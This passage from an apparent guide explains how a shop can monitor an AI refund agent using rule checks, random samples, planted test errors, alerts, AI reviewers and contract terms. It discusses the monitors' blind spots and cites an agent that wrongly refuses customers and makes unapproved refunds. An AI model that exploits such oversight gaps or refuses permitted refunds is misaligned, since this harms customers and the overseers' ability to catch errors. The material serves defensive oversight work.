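Each comparison takes almost no work once someone has written the rules and connected the form, the orders and the ledger. But the check covers only what is in the rules, and it would miss a wrongful refusal because there would be no payment to compare.

### What a random sample can show

Someone also has to review cases that no rule flagged. The shop can choose cases at random and have a clerk read the email, the order history and the ledger before opening the agent's explanation. It should choose from the incoming emails rather than the agent's log, which may be missing some runs. These reviews can catch failures the rules missed, and they let the shop estimate its failure rate.

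If a share $p$ of cases is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases are all right is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the clerk reviews 300 and finds nothing wrong. The failure rate at which a sample that clean would turn up only 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

Rarer failures need far more reviews. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of meeting none must be 5%, so $0.999^n = 0.05$ and

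$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

Both results assume that the clerk recognises every wrong case. If the clerk catches only 40% of them, a randomly chosen case leads to a finding with probability $0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$, and

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9996} \approx 7{,}488.$$

The clean sample of 300 is weaker evidence too. It then shows only that the true rate is probably below about 2.5%.

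| Aim | Cases to review | Clerk time at three minutes each | Cost at £16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the failure rate is below about 1% | 300 | 15 hours | £240 |
| Meet a one-in-1,000 failure | 3,000 | 150 hours | £2,400 |
| Recognise one, with a 40% catch rate | 7,500 | 375 hours | £6,000 |

If a shop has 10,000 cases in a month and exactly ten are failures, the second task is slightly easier, because a large sample covers much of the month's cases. About 2,600 reviews would be enough, which would still take 130 hours.

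Random review measures common failures well but often misses rare ones. A sample of 300 runs has a 26% chance of including a one-in-1,000 failure. A clean sample from March is also weak evidence about April if the vendor changed the model in between. The shop can also review the runs in which the agent's final confidence was lowest, since these are more likely to have failed. It should count them separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make the estimated failure rate too high.

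### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Whether the figure is 3,000 or 7,500 reviews depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which they can't judge for themselves. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and were often highly confident when they missed one. A shop can measure that share by putting cases with known errors into the clerk's queue.

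Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport spotted an average of 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who score below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

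That 88% may overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of packed bags. Planted refunds would also be easy to spot if they always had round amounts or came from the same few customers.

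Testing programmes can also lapse. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no projection results in 2013. Officials said software problems had left the feature switched off for long periods on some new machines. In a separate programme, testers tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When outside contractors ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than local testers had recorded. Officials suspected the local tests hadn't stayed secret.

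Planting known errors may improve reviewers' work as well as measure it, but mainly for errors like the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, extra displays with a known target raised detection of the most often planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planting targets with having two people read each image. With simulated tumours, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, so people seem to have become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one. For a shop, planting is therefore more dependable as a way to measure the catch rate than as a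 way to raise it.

Planted errors have also worked as a test of people reviewing AI. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but 29% of two-point errors. A shop should therefore plant some small errors, such as a £45 refund for a £40 item, as well as obvious ones, such as a £400 refund for the same item.

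The shop can copy a finished case, change the order or the amount in the copy, and disconnect it from the payment system so that nobody sends or reverses real money. Reviewing 50 of these copies takes two and a half hours. If the clerk catches 20 of the errors, the catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. The shop would then need between about 5,600 and 10,900 reviews to recognise a one-in-1,000 failure. Planting more errors and pooling the results over several months would narrow that range. Staff may resent secret tests. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

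### Alerts for particular actions

A general risk score leaves the clerk to work out what is wrong. An alert tied to one action can state the problem, and software can hold the action until someone decides. This raises the chance that a clerk notices a failure and the chance of stopping it in time. For the refund agent, the shop might hold:

- any refund above £100
- any refund more than 30 days after delivery that lacks a manager's approval
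- a second refund on the same order
- a payment to a card other than the one the customer used.

Exporting customer records needs no alert if the shop has removed the agent's permission to do it.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to test agents on simulated versions of ten business products. Code checks every change an agent attempts, and a person reviews every run that the code flags. The benchmark measures agents' conduct, so it can't show how many failures such alerts would catch at a real company. Some evidence on false alarms comes from the checkpoint that Nian and colleagues built, which wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless calls. At that rate, 10,000 refunds a month would produce about 120 needless holds, or six hours of work.

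These alerts miss actions nobody anticipated, and they also fail when a rule is too broad. If half the shop's products cost more than £100, clerks will soon develop the same alarm fatigue that vague flags cause and approve held refunds without reading them.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every run, which no clerk has time to do, and failed runs often contain evidence of the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases the agents didn't use that evidence.

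In the same study, an AI model also labeled which remedies could have addressed each failure. It chose an independent AI judge for 74% of failures, a fixed statement of the task for 67%, rechecking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings for 43%, and human review for 33%. But an AI model may overrate AI review, and nobody reran the agents with the remedies in place. Every run in the sample had failed, so the study can't show how often a judge would flag good work.

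*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested this more directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The best one cost about $0.30 a paper. At that price, reviewing 10,000 refunds would cost about $3,000, and probably less because a refund is much shorter than a paper.

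Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many may have been correct, since the papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to read them all. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The eleven systems in Litvak's results often missed the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a one in 6,500 chance of getting past all of them, but seven of the 100 did. All seven were omissions, such as the deletion of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. AI reviewers may therefore be weakest at catching omissions, the kind of failure that matters most in the kettle case, where the agent never looked at the second order.

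An AI reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent if it sees the same incomplete record, works from the same ambiguous policy or uses the same model. Suppose 200 refunds are wrong and a reviewer misses 30% of them, leaving 60. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave 18 if its misses were independent of the first's. But if 50 of the 200 are wrong because the order database both reviewers rely on omitted purchases, neither can find those 50. Giving the reviewer the customer's form and the payment ledger would probably help more than adding another reviewer.

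Instructions affect how thoroughly an AI reviewer checks. In a test from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts for wrong financial figures and could look up the true ones. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. The shop should therefore specify which records the reviewer must open for each refund, and avoid telling it that the agent is nearly always right.

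A good AI reviewer can also leave people less able to take over from it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much checking practice to give its staff. With a better automatic checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors instead of 86.8%, but it stops giving staff practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if it had used the weaker checker. Those figures are modelled, but the paper also cites an observational study of hospital doctors who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes may explain some of the fall.

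### Screens, time and authority

Review screens can list what a correct result requires and what the agent assumed. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested such a display, people became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. A shop that builds one should fill it from its own records. For example, it could show the reviewer both of the customer's orders and ask which one arrived broken before revealing the agent's choice. This would take some programming and add a few seconds to each review. Its effect on catch rates is unknown, but the shop could measure it by planting errors.

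Reviewers also need time reserved for checking. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours checking. The bank might pay more than if its staff had done the work by hand. Buyers should include review hours when they compare an agent's cost with an employee's, because unbudgeted hours are easy to cut.

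Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, require it to redo work or contest its output. Leaving this vague can be expensive. Suppose an agent working around the clock makes 10,000 refunds a month, or about 14 an hour. A faulty update on Friday evening makes every refund £40 too high, and the weekend clerk notices but has to wait 63 hours for a manager to stop the agent. The delay costs the shop about £35,000. A clerk with the power to stop the agent might sometimes do so when it was working properly, but that would usually delay refunds by only a few hours.

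Some regulated industries require regular practice as well as authority. Gan and Gan describe a US rule under which nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. The shop could require much less, such as having each clerk process 50 refunds a month without the agent.

### Contract terms

Contracts mostly affect the beginning of the chain, by determining which records the buyer can get. Passi and Singh recommend making access to incident logs, independent assessment, and duties to keep and disclose records conditions of adopting an agent. They would also define an incident in advance, and include unauthorised tool use as well as security breaches. For the refund shop, useful terms would include:

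- raw logs that the shop can export, with each tool's inputs and outputs, kept for at least a year
- notice within a fixed number of days when the vendor learns that logs were incomplete or wrong
- a written definition of every displayed rate, and warning before it changes
- the right to bring in an independent reviewer and to publish the findings.

The second term addresses cases like Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Microsoft fixed a gap in the audit log and did not plan to tell customers. The term would still cover only faults the vendor knows about. To look for others, the shop could change a setting and make a test refund once a month, then check that both appear in the log.

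Negotiating these terms takes money for legal fees and bargaining power, and a small shop may have little bargaining power. A right to logs helps only if someone reads them. If the vendor refuses the terms, the shop can still keep its own copies of customers' requests and its own payment records, which are enough for most of the comparisons above.

### A plan for 10,000 refunds a month

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 200 wrong. It pays for the wrong item or pays the wrong amount in 100 cases, makes 40 late refunds without approval, and wrongly refuses 60 of the 1,000 customers it turns down. The program uses the returns form to find 90 of the 100 wrong payments. It misses the other ten because those customers pick the wrong item on the form, and it also raises 100 false mismatches. The shop would replace these made-up numbers with its own after the first month.

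| Measure | Cases a clerk opens | Hours | Wrong cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that don't match the returns form | 190 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Late refunds held for lack of approval | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Random sample of refusals | 200 | 10 | 12 |
| Random sample of all cases | 300 | 15 | 6, of which about 2 are new |
| Planted errors | 20 | 1 | 20, all planted |
| Total | 750 | 37.5 | About 144 real ones |

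The clerk's time costs £600 a month, compared with £8,000 to check every case. In 130 of the wrong cases, the software flags a specific discrepancy. If the clerk recognises 90% of those and 40% of the other 14, the shop catches about 123 of the 200, or 61%. Most of the improvement comes from two rules and a form, and the clerk finds almost nothing new in the 15 hours spent on the general sample. The shop pays for those hours to learn about failures that its rules don't cover.

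Refusals are the main weakness because the clerk sees only 12 of the 60 wrong refusals. An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 refusals and choose 150 for the clerk, with the other 50 still chosen at random. If those 150 included half of the wrong refusals, the clerk would see about 30 of them in the same ten hours.

The shop should also decide in advance when to stop the agent. With 190 mismatches a month, a normal day has about six. Twenty in one day would almost never happen by chance, so at that point the clerk could pause all payments and look for the cause.

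The dashboard helps with several parts of this plan. If the inbox received 10,000 requests and the dashboard counts 9,700 sessions, the shop knows to look for 300 missing cases. Technical health figures show when the agent is crashing. Quality scores cover every conversation, so a large drop could be the first sign of trouble with work that leaves no payment. When mismatches rise sharply, the changelog and traces can help the clerk find the cause. The clerk can then block the agent from the dashboard while someone fixes it.
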